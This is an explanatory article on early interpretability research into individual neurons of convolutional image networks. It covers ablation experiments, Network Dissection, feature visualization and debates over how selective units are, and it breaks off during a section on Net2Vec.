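# Individual neurons as causal units in early convolutional network interpretability

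## Units, interventions and the claim under test

A convolutional neural network is a program for processing images whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A training procedure sets these weights by adjusting them little by little on labelled examples. Such networks became the standard tool of image recognition after 2012, when one of them, AlexNet, won the ImageNet competition for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. They worked well, but nobody could explain in any detail how. Interpretability research tries to explain this, and between about 2013 and 2020 one strand of it focused on individual artificial neurons. Researchers looked for the images that activate a neuron most strongly, gave the neuron a name such as "airplane" or "snow", and in the later studies switched it off or on to see what happened to the output. Some of the results show that one neuron, or about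 twenty, can matter a great deal for a particular class or object. The evidence that a whole network can be broken down into such neurons is much weaker.

### From pixels to a class score

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes several networks, including VGG-16, which has a simple design. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a small template that covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights, plus a constant called the bias. At every position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the corresponding pixel value, adds up the products and the bias, and replaces any negative total with zero. The results for one filter form a new grid called its feature map, with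 high numbers where the patch resembles the template. Each number in the feature map is an activation.

Filters in the second layer do the same thing to the 64 maps of the first, and so on upwards. Write a_k(p) for the activation of filter k at position p. Then

a_k(p) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(j, d) · a_j(p + d))

where the sum runs over every map j in the layer below and every offset d within the 3 by 3 patch. After every two or three such layers a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width of the maps. The maps shrink while the filters multiply, from 64 to 128, 256 and finally 512. In the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, which researchers label conv5_3, each of the 512 filters has 4,608 weights of its own and a map of 14 by 14 positions. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from every number in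 the layer below. The last of them has one neuron per class, and its outputs are the class scores. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum.

AlexNet follows the same plan, with five convolutional layers and 256 filters in the last one. Many single-neuron studies used these two architectures trained on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by kind of scene (kitchen, coast, ski resort) rather than by object.

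It is not obvious what counts as one neuron in such a network. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, described a feature map as the record of a single neuron scanned across the image. Each map in their first layer actually has 576 neurons, one at each position, but they all share one set of 26 weights and so perform the same operation in different places. They share weights because a detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in the others. If the digit moves, the pattern in the map moves with it and otherwise stays the same. In this sense, a snow detector in the top left corner and one in the bottom right are the same detector, and it makes sense to give them the same name.

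Later researchers mostly kept this view. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, call the learned filter the "basic unit of computation" in a convolutional network. When Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) remove a "unit" from such a network in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, they remove the entire map. A unit, then, is one filter together with its map. In a fully connected layer, which has no positions, it is a single number. (Le Cun and colleagues used "unit" for each separate position, a trap for anyone who goes back to the older papers.)

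Treating each map as one unit saves a great deal of work. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, has 43,264 neurons but only 256 maps. However, a total over a whole map doesn't show where the unit was active. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position and one for the filter, and gives the example of a unit for floppy ears. Learning where in a photograph this unit was active is more interesting than learning only that it helped the network classify the photograph as a Labrador retriever.

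Instead of explaining a network unit by unit, one could just as well take a weighted sum of units, such as 0.8 times a snow unit plus 0.6 times a tree unit, and ask which images make it large. Researchers call such a combination a direction, because a layer's activations at one position are a point in a space with one axis per unit. A single unit is the special case with all the weight on one axis. Much of the later dispute is about whether those axes deserve special attention.

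### Why start with single neurons?

Early interpretability research studied individual neurons partly because neuroscience had done so. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe measuring how single neurons respond to stimuli as the canonical first approach to the nervous system, one that has produced several Nobel Prizes. The experimenter places an electrode beside a cell, presents a range of stimuli and notes which of them make the cell fire. From such recordings, Horace Barlow developed his 1972 "neuron doctrine", which held that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

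An extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires for every instance of one specific thing and for nothing else. The name began as a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT, when the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by cutting out the brain cells that encode his mother. In Ann-Sophie Barwich's retelling in *The Value of Failure in Science*, the patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own. Encouraged, the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. The story describes an ablation experiment with a perfect result, and researchers later attempted something very similar on image networks.

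Others meant the idea seriously. Jerzy Konorski had predicted "gnostic" neurons that respond to faces, hands and other complex stimuli, as Roy (2013) recounts in *An extension of the localist representation theory*. Researchers recording from electrodes deep in the brains of epilepsy patients later found a cell that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It did not behave quite as a grandmother cell should, because according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did not respond to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, pictured without Aniston.

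Researchers have disputed ever since what such cells prove. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers took highly selective neurons as support for localist codes, in which one neuron stands for one thing. Plaut and McClelland objected to this inference in their reply, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. They argued that Bowers had too narrow a view of what distributed codes can look like. In a distributed code, a concept corresponds to a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. The objection also applies to artificial networks, where finding a few very selective neurons does not tell us what kind of code the rest of the network uses. Bowers himself acknowledged in *Grandmother cells and localist representations* that the vast majority of neuroscientists reject grandmother cells out of hand, though he attributed this partly to conceptual confusion, and he turned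 to recordings from artificial networks for help. In a commentary on Barwich's article, Roy (2020) was still contesting the verdict that the idea of grandmother cells had failed.

Researchers studying artificial networks took up the single-cell method at about the time neuroscience was beginning to doubt it. As Leavitt and Morcos observe, neuroscience seemed by then to be moving from single cells towards whole populations. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares its procedure for labelling units to the one neuroscientists use on biological neurons. Morcos and colleagues modelled their measure of class selectivity (how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others) on indices from systems neuroscience.

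The better reason for starting with single neurons is practical. In a network, unlike a brain, a researcher can read every unit exactly, set any unit to any value and run the same image again. The units are also finite in number and already defined by the network's architecture. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of causal methods, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that a researcher can therefore test all of them without any prior hypothesis about how the network does its task. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, testing every unit takes 512 passes through the test images, one with each unit altered.

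Sets of units are too numerous to test exhaustively. There are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so in practice researchers rank the units individually and then remove the top-ranked ones together. Directions can't be searched exhaustively even in principle, because there are infinitely many. Finding a promising one usually takes an extra tool, such as a classifier trained on the activations, and Mueller and colleagues warn that these tools introduce confounds of their own. These difficulties are a good reason to look at individual units first, but they are not evidence that units are the right parts of the network to study.

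### Interventions and indirect effects

Observing a unit shows only what its activation correlates with. A unit that detects trees may be highly active on pictures of ski slopes because ski slopes have trees, even if later layers give its output almost no weight. To test whether the unit affects the network's output, a researcher has to set its activation to a chosen value, leave the weights unchanged, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the result with the original output.

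Mueller and colleagues take their definition of the resulting quantity from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect. The indirect effect of a unit z on an input x is

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output, z₁ is the unit's natural activation on that input, and z₂ is the value the experimenter imposes. The word "do" distinguishes imposing a value from observing it.

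Suppose a network's score for "ski resort" is 1 + 0.5 × snow + 0.25 × tree, and that on one photograph the snow unit has activation 6 and the tree unit has activation 4. The score is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Setting the snow unit to zero lowers the score to 2, so the unit's indirect effect is 5 − 2 = 3. A positive effect means the unit was raising the score, and a negative effect means it was lowering it. The effect also depends on the replacement value. If the experimenter instead set the snow unit to its average over many photographs, say 2, the score would be 3 and the indirect effect would be only 2.

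Ablation means fixing a unit at a constant, usually zero. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping units to their average activation did more damage in their networks than clamping them to zero, although the average is the gentler replacement in the toy example. They used zero for all their ablation experiments. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also forced units to zero, without retraining the network afterwards. The measure m varies more from study to study. It can be a class score on one image, as above, or accuracy over thousands of images, and a unit that matters by one measure may hardly matter by another.

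The toy example is also misleadingly simple because the contributions of its two units add up. Real networks contain many steps that are not additive, such as max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in a block. This matters for the terms "necessary" and "sufficient", which the literature borrows from logic. A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that set remains, or if switching the set on produces the behaviour. Suppose a score equals the larger of two activations, both of which are 5. Either unit is sufficient and neither is necessary, since the score stays at 5 when one of them is removed. Someone who tested the units one at a time would find an indirect effect of zero for each and might conclude that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos warn of this mistake where several neurons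 carry the same information. If the score instead equals the smaller of the two activations, each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient.

The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency. On a test where guessing gives 50%, their VGG-16 distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the 20 most important units of conv5_3 reduced this to 53.5%, while removing the other 492 instead left it at 77.7%. For this one task, the 20 units come close to being both necessary and sufficient. However, the experiment isolated 20 outputs rather than a working network of 20 neurons, because the twelve convolutional layers below were intact and each of the 20 units takes its input from all 512 units of the layer beneath it.

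### From looking to intervening

Researchers were slow to intervene on units, and at first they had little need to. Mueller and colleagues begin their history in 1986, when David Rumelhart and his co-authors published the backpropagation training algorithm and checked their small networks by reading every weight and activation. Through the 1990s, others extracted explicit rules from networks, often after pruning them to a manageable size. Researchers were already removing units in the late 1980s, but they did so to make networks small enough to read. As networks grew, the rules became too many to follow, and visualization replaced them in the 2000s.

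After AlexNet appeared in 2012, researchers increasingly shared a few large, pretrained networks and wanted methods fast enough for them. So in the early 2010s they favoured pictures of what excites a unit and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a class score. Mueller and colleagues class these methods as correlational. They date the first signs of the current causal work to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force neurons on or off and to alter activations directly. Most of the examples Mueller and colleagues give come from outside image classification, in work on word representations, image generation and, from 2020, language models. Morcos and colleagues also carried out ablations on image classifiers in 2018.

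Researchers called units "detectors" before experiments had tested what the word implies. *Network Dissection* counts a unit as a "detector" for a concept if the regions where it is most active overlap sufficiently with the regions that people have labelled with that concept. This overlap score measures what the unit responds to. The word "detector" also suggests that the rest of the network uses the unit to detect something, which the score does not measure.

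### Three claims

Early work on single units often ran together three claims that need different evidence.

The naming claim is that units have meanings a person can put into words. Observation can support this claim, and Bau and colleagues supported it in 2017 without altering any activations. They saw that a good match between a unit and a concept is not enough by itself, because if most directions in a layer matched some concept, the units would not be special and naming them might be a poor way to understand the layer. So they compared the units with random directions in the same layer.

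The causal claim is that removing or activating a unit changes the network's behaviour in the way its name predicts. For example, removing the snow unit should damage the recognition of ski resorts but not of kitchens. Finding that removal has some effect is not very informative, since this will be true of many units. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ask whether a unit that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role. The naming claim can hold where the causal claim fails, as with the tree unit whose output carries almost no weight. A unit may also have a large effect on some class even though nobody can find a name for it.

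The decomposition claim, that the whole network can be explained as a collection of such units, is the most ambitious. Bau and colleagues lean towards a version of it in 2020, suggesting that object-detecting units split the recognition of each kind of scene into "simpler sub-problems". Even many successful ablations do not establish this claim if researchers pick out the units that look most promising. They would have to show that the named units account for most of the network's behaviour across most classes and images, and that the unnamed units are unimportant or can be named too. They would also have to describe how the later layers combine the named units into a score, in terms simple enough to count as an explanation. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, its name describes only part of what it does.

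## What single units respond to

Researchers tested the naming claim first because the test required only a trained network and a large collection of images. They ran the images through the network, ranked them by how strongly each one activated a given unit, and looked at the highest-ranked images. These often had something obvious in common, such as dogs, lamps or grass. It is harder to tell whether the common element also describes how the unit responds to lower-ranked images. The studies disagree about this, largely because they measure different parts of the ranking.

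### Projecting an activation back to the image

A photograph that strongly activates a unit also contains much that has little effect on it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed a way to remove this irrelevant content. They took a network much like AlexNet, chose one strong activation, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse until they reached the pixels. To reverse the pooling steps, they recorded where each maximum came from in the forward pass and returned the value to that position. At each layer they also set negative values to zero and applied flipped versions of the original filters. The result resembles a small piece of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out.

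"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) shows the nine strongest activations for each of a random selection of units, projected back to the input pixels. In layer 2 the units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, or to text. Some units in layer 4 responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some in layer 5 to whole objects in various poses, such as keyboards. For one unit in layer 5 the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

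To check the method, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test photographs. At each position they recorded the activation of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly, and the probability the network gave to the correct class. The activation dropped when the square covered the region shown in the projection, so the projection had located what excited the unit. The class probability did not always depend on the same region. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the unit responded to people's faces, but the classifier was most sensitive to a dog. The most active unit is therefore not always the most important to the classification. In the published version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged a related shortcoming, that their method shows a single activation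 and not the joint activity of a layer.

### Asking people to name the units

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) paid raters to name what units responded to. They compared two networks that shared AlexNet's architecture, one trained on the objects of ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories in Places. Since Places has no object labels, any units that detect objects in the second network would be a by-product of learning scenes.

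For each unit, raters saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, showing only the regions responsible for the activation. They wrote down what the images had in common, marked any that did not fit, and assigned the concept to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. The researchers also added three images that did not belong, and raters had to reject these before they could submit their answers. A unit's precision is the percentage of its 60 images that fit the label. If a rater wrote "lamp" and rejected 10 of the 60 images, the precision was 50/60, or 83%.

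Zhou and colleagues compared the kinds of concept in each layer using only units with a precision above 75%, which made up about 60% of each layer. Colours and simple elements were common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on objects. After pooling, the scene network's last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network combined its object units with another representation, perhaps one based on textures or parts.

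The researchers also examined why units had emerged for these objects and not others. The number of units for each object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object appears in photographs of scenes, but strongly (0.84) with how often it was the most informative object for telling scenes apart. This suggests that training produces units for objects that are useful to the task, though the evidence is only a correlation across types of object.

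### Network Dissection

Raters are slow, and two raters may describe the same images differently. Bau and colleagues automated the labelling in 2017 using Broden, a collection of images in which people had already marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Network Dissection measures how well each unit's activations outline each of these concepts.

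The procedure first runs every image through the network and finds, for each unit k, the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. Call this region M_k, and call the region that people marked for concept c L_c. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either one covers, with both areas summed over the images:

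IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the regions marked "bus" cover 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both, the union is 2,700 pixels and the score is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its highest score exceeded 0.04, and labeled it with the concept that gave that score.

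That cutoff is low. Two regions of equal size reach it by sharing just under 8% of their area. But high scores are often impossible, because the marked region covers only about 0.5% of the image area. If a concept fills 5% of the area, a unit whose marked region lies entirely inside the concept can score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

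People also checked the labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places. The check included only units with human descriptions from the earlier study that a group of raters had confirmed. Raters then judged whether the automatic label, or the human one, described most of the image patches that activated the unit.

| Layer | Units with a confirmed human description | Automatic label accepted | Human label accepted on a second check |
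|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 91% |

The second column counts the units that people could describe, not the units that passed the 0.04 cutoff. The percentages to its right apply only to those describable units. In conv5, for example, raters accepted the automatic label for about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The method does worst in conv1, where Broden has too few labels for the patterns. A unit that consistently responds to something Broden lacks will still score badly.

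The number of detectors depended a good deal on a network's training and architecture. Networks trained on Places had more than networks trained on ImageNet. In a version of AlexNet without the fully connected layers, tripling the width of the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors, but widening it further added few new concepts. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A network can evidently do its task equally well with fewer units that match a concept, so it is risky to assume that the task requires such units.

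### Images made to excite a unit

Researchers can also construct an image that activates a unit instead of searching for one. This technique, activation maximization, starts from random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

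where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about the network GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), traces the idea to work by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Most of the later research concerned the penalty. Without one, the image fills up with fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. With a very strong one, such as a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, it becomes unclear how much of the image comes from the unit and how much from the penalty.

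A single optimized image can also hide the other kinds of thing a unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, tried to recover them. They collected images that strongly activate a unit, clustered them by their activations in a high layer, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the optimization from that average instead of from noise. For the "grocery store" output neuron in a version of AlexNet, this yielded images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park, all facets of one concept. A unit in the first fully connected layer was harder to name. It seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and its 15 strongest images also included whales and sharks, so they suggested calling it a "something underwater" unit.

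*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* found no noticeably different facets in the first two layers, and increasingly diverse ones from the third layer upwards. However, the examples were picked by hand and the number of clusters was set manually, so the method cannot establish how many facets a unit has. Some units do not seem to have a unifying concept, such as one in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

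### How selective is a selective unit?

All of these methods concentrate on a unit's strongest responses. The class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used takes every test image into account. They averaged the unit's activation over the images of each class, took the highest of these averages, μ_max, and compared it with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

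A unit that averages 8 on butterflies and 2 on everything else has a selectivity index of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues noted that a unit carrying a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does register such units. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines a different "class selectivity index", which uses only the class labels of the images that activate a unit most.

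In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several of these measures by applying them to the same units. They recorded the responses of about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and its first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. To approximate Zhou and colleagues' precision measure without raters, they took the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and calculated the share that belonged to the most common class. They counted a unit as an object detector if its precision was above 75%, although Zhou and colleagues had applied that threshold to labels of every kind, including colours and textures.

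Of the top 60 images for unit 1199 in fc6, 59 show Monarch butterflies, and the unit's selectivity index is 0.92. These figures make it look like an excellent Monarch detector, but the 59 images are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the data, and another 72 Monarchs do not activate the unit at all. The measure has this limitation for other classes too. The data contain 721,536 photographs in 1,000 classes, or about 720 per class, so even if a unit's top 60 images all show one class, they cover only about 8% of an average class.

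Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest "informedness", which is the share of the class above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. For unit 1199 the highest value was 0.82. A threshold passed by 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other photographs would give this value. About 1,100 Monarchs and 57,600 other images would pass, so about 98% of the images above the threshold would be false alarms. Gale and colleagues put this share above 99%, slightly higher than their own counts allow. The share is high mainly because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. A Monarch would still be eleven times as likely as another photograph to pass this threshold. The unit therefore carries information about Monarchs, but the rest of the network could not identify one from this unit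 alone.

No other unit came close to being a grandmother cell either. One test measured the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than every image outside the class. The highest share was only 8%, for unit 255 in fc7, again with Monarchs. The measures also conflicted. In fc7, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Unit 31 in fc7 had the highest index of any hidden unit, 0.94, yet only 11 of its top 100 images came from a single class. Unit 0 scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was the orangutan.

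This happens because the index compares average activations. Most units in these layers are inactive on most images, so μ_rest is very small and even a modest average for one class produces a high index. A unit that responded only to one photograph of a butterfly would score 1, the maximum. The index would be 0.06 for a unit that averaged 0.9 on butterflies and 0.8 on every other class, even if all its top-ranked images were butterflies.

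Gale and colleagues found similar problems with units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. The best of these in VGG-16, unit 20 of the last convolutional layer, responded at least slightly to 99% of buses but also to 49% of other images. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 53 showed buses. That makes it a poor detector, but 53 is far more than chance would give, since only 300 of the 100,000 test images showed buses. Several of the GoogLeNet units had no buses in their top 100, which is much harder to reconcile with the label.

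Gale and colleagues also showed people synthesized images for AlexNet's units and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of output units. These results don't contradict the 76% in the table above, because the earlier study also accepted colours, shapes and textures, for which Gale and colleagues told participants to answer "no".

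Their measures are also strict because they compare units with ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet gives each breed of dog its own class. People described the images for unit 183 of the last convolutional layer as "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever. A unit that responded to every dog would look unselective by these measures. A low hit rate is also unsurprising if a network has six lamp units for six types of lamp, as Zhou and colleagues found. Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology, but the word implies a reliability that none of their units had. A name based on a unit's top images describes what it responds to most strongly, but is a poor guide to everything else that activates it.

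### Predicting what activates a unit

A good description of a unit should help people predict its behaviour on new images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on units from nine layers of InceptionV1. Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a square patch hidden. The patch was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Most could consult nine reference images for the unit, which were synthesized images, natural photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the important patch. A control group had none.

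Guessing would give 50%. Participants recruited online were right 66% to 67% of the time with every type of reference image, and 60% of the time with none. Two of the researchers took the test and scored between 68% and 73% with reference images, so carelessness among the participants does not explain the result. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave 63%. The reference images helped a little, but the synthesized ones were no better than ordinary photographs. Accuracy varied widely between units. People did well on a few, including one that apparently responded to yellow and black, but were close to guessing on many others.

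In "How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?", "causal understanding" means understanding what causes a unit to fire. Zimmermann and colleagues altered the image and measured the unit's response, but never altered the unit itself. Even a perfect score from participants would not have supported the claim that individual units play a causal role in the network.

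### Intuition and selected examples

In their 2020 position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt warned that pictures of a unit can make researchers feel they understand it, whether or not the pictures are faithful. They identified three assumptions that such pictures encourage: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit represents the network. The first assumption can fail, as in an example they borrowed from Ferenc Huszár of a unit that responds to random noise. The "optimal" image for that unit may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that excites it. Researchers can also choose the examples that best fit their story, deliberately or not. Morcos and Leavitt recommended showing where an example falls in the full distribution of responses, and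 being most sceptical of the pictures that seem most intuitive.

*Feature Visualization*, which predates the 2021 experiment, offers the best defence of visualization. It argues that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. The 2021 experiment gives this argument little support, at least for human viewers. The article's stronger argument is that even genuine examples can mislead by showing only one facet of a unit, so the picture is a hypothesis to check. For example, the optimized image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, so fur seemed a better description. The photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled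 dog fur, broadly confirmed this.

When researchers carry them out, checks of this kind answer only the first of the three objections. The other two concern what the unit does for the network. To address those, Morcos and Leavitt propose a falsifiable test in which researchers remove the units selective for a feature such as curves and see whether accuracy on images of round objects falls in proportion to the units' selectivity.

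## How many units a class or concept needs

None of the hidden units that Gale and colleagues examined could reliably identify a class by itself, but several together might. To find out how many are needed, a researcher can train a separate classifier on a layer's activations, restrict it to fewer and fewer units, and measure how much its performance drops. The classifier only reads the activations and doesn't change the network, so these experiments show where a layer holds information about a class and whether that information is in one unit or spread across many.

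### Ranking filters by classifier weight

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for grandmother cells in AlexNet. They measured each filter's average precision to see how it responds to a whole class and not only to the images that activate it most strongly. To calculate average precision, one ranks all the test objects by the filter's response, then goes down the list and records, at each member of the class, the share of objects so far that belong to the class. The average of these shares is the filter's score. A perfect cat filter would rank all cats above all other objects and score 1.

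The objects came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects of 20 classes. After pooling, each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer produces a 6 by 6 grid of numbers. Agrawal and colleagues kept only the largest number in each grid, so each object was represented by a list of 256 numbers. They found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, the precision of even the five best filters fell quickly as they detected more of the class's objects.

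They then counted how many filters each class needs. For each class they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes

s = b + Σ w_k · a_k

from the 256 numbers a_k and assigns the object to the class if s is above zero. A weight w_k far from zero, in either direction, suggests that filter k matters to the decision, so they ranked the filters by the absolute size of their weights. They took the top filter, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on up to all 256. These subsets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. They trained a new classifier on every subset and expressed its average precision as a share of what all 256 filters achieve together. In a network trained only on ImageNet, the classes differed a great deal:

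| Class | Filters for half of full performance | Filters for 90% of full performance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Chair | 5 | 35 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, a median of 10 filters was enough to reach half of full performance, but reaching 90% took a median of 40.

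These counts are rough. The subsets grow in jumps, from 50 to 80 to 100, so "100" for sofas means only that 80 were too few. Ranking by weight also may not find the best subset. If two filters respond almost identically, the classifier can split the weight between them, and both drop in the ranking. A filter with generally low activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect, which raises its rank. A better choice of filters might do as well with fewer, so the counts are upper limits. Half of full performance is also easier to reach for people than for sofas, because a filter that ranked objects at random would have an average precision about equal to the class's share of the objects, and people are the most common objects in PASCAL VOC.

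Later layers concentrate the information in fewer units. In AlexNet's second fully connected layer, fc7, one unit was enough to reach half of full performance on 7 of the 20 classes. After fine-tuning (further training on the PASCAL objects), one unit was enough for 18. Reaching 90% of full performance still took between 2 and 40 units, depending on the class.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether the strength of a response matters by replacing every positive activation with 1. Mean average precision in classifying PASCAL images fell from 65.6% to 60.8% for the last convolutional layer, and only from 74.1% to 73.7% for fc7. These classifiers can therefore get most of the information they need from which units are active and where. The naming methods, by contrast, rely on the differences between weak and strong responses.

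### Do different classes share filters?

Agrawal and colleagues called a code distributed if a single feature cannot pick out a class but a group of features can. The subset counts support this description for most classes. The researchers also calculated what fraction of the 50 highest-ranked filters for each class any two classes shared. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 256 filters would share 19.5% on average. The classes mostly shared few filters, though related classes shared more, and the researchers took this as a further sign of a distributed code.

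That conclusion doesn't follow. A localist code would give every class its own filters, so different classes would share none. In a distributed code as Plaut and McClelland understood it, each unit takes part in several concepts, so classes should share a good number of filters, and low overlap would count against such a code. Under the definition that Agrawal and colleagues chose, overlap is irrelevant, because recognising a sofa could require 30 filters together whether or not some of them also help to recognise cows.

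The measure could hardly have shown that classes use separate filters either. Twenty lists of 50 make 1,000 entries, and there are only 256 filters, so each filter must appear on 3.9 lists on average. Even if the lists were as different as possible, two classes would share 15.4% of their filters on average, not far below the 19.5% expected by chance. This minimum is so high because the comparison used 50 filters for every class, including people, for whom 15 were enough to reach 90%. Comparing only as many filters as each class needs would have been a better test. The evidence for a distributed code is the number of filters each class needs.

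### Learning a weight for every filter

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended this approach from 20 classes to 1,189 of the concepts in Broden, the labelled collection used in Network Dissection. They first argued that at least some concepts must correspond to combinations of filters, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene. This assumes that the network needs to represent all those concepts, which its training task may not require, but their experiments do not depend on the assumption.

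One task was to outline a concept in an image. They kept Network Dissection's threshold for each filter k, written T_k. For each concept they then learned one weight per filter and computed, at each position p,

M(p) = σ(Σ w_k · [a_k(p) > T_k])

The bracket is 1 if the filter's activation is above its threshold at that position and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the position counts as part of the concept if that value is above 0.5. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the best single filter using the same training images they used to learn the weights, then scored both the filter and the weighted combination on new images. They included only images that contain the concept, so false positives in other images did not lower a filter's score. The other task was to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, using a weighted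 sum of the filters' average activations.

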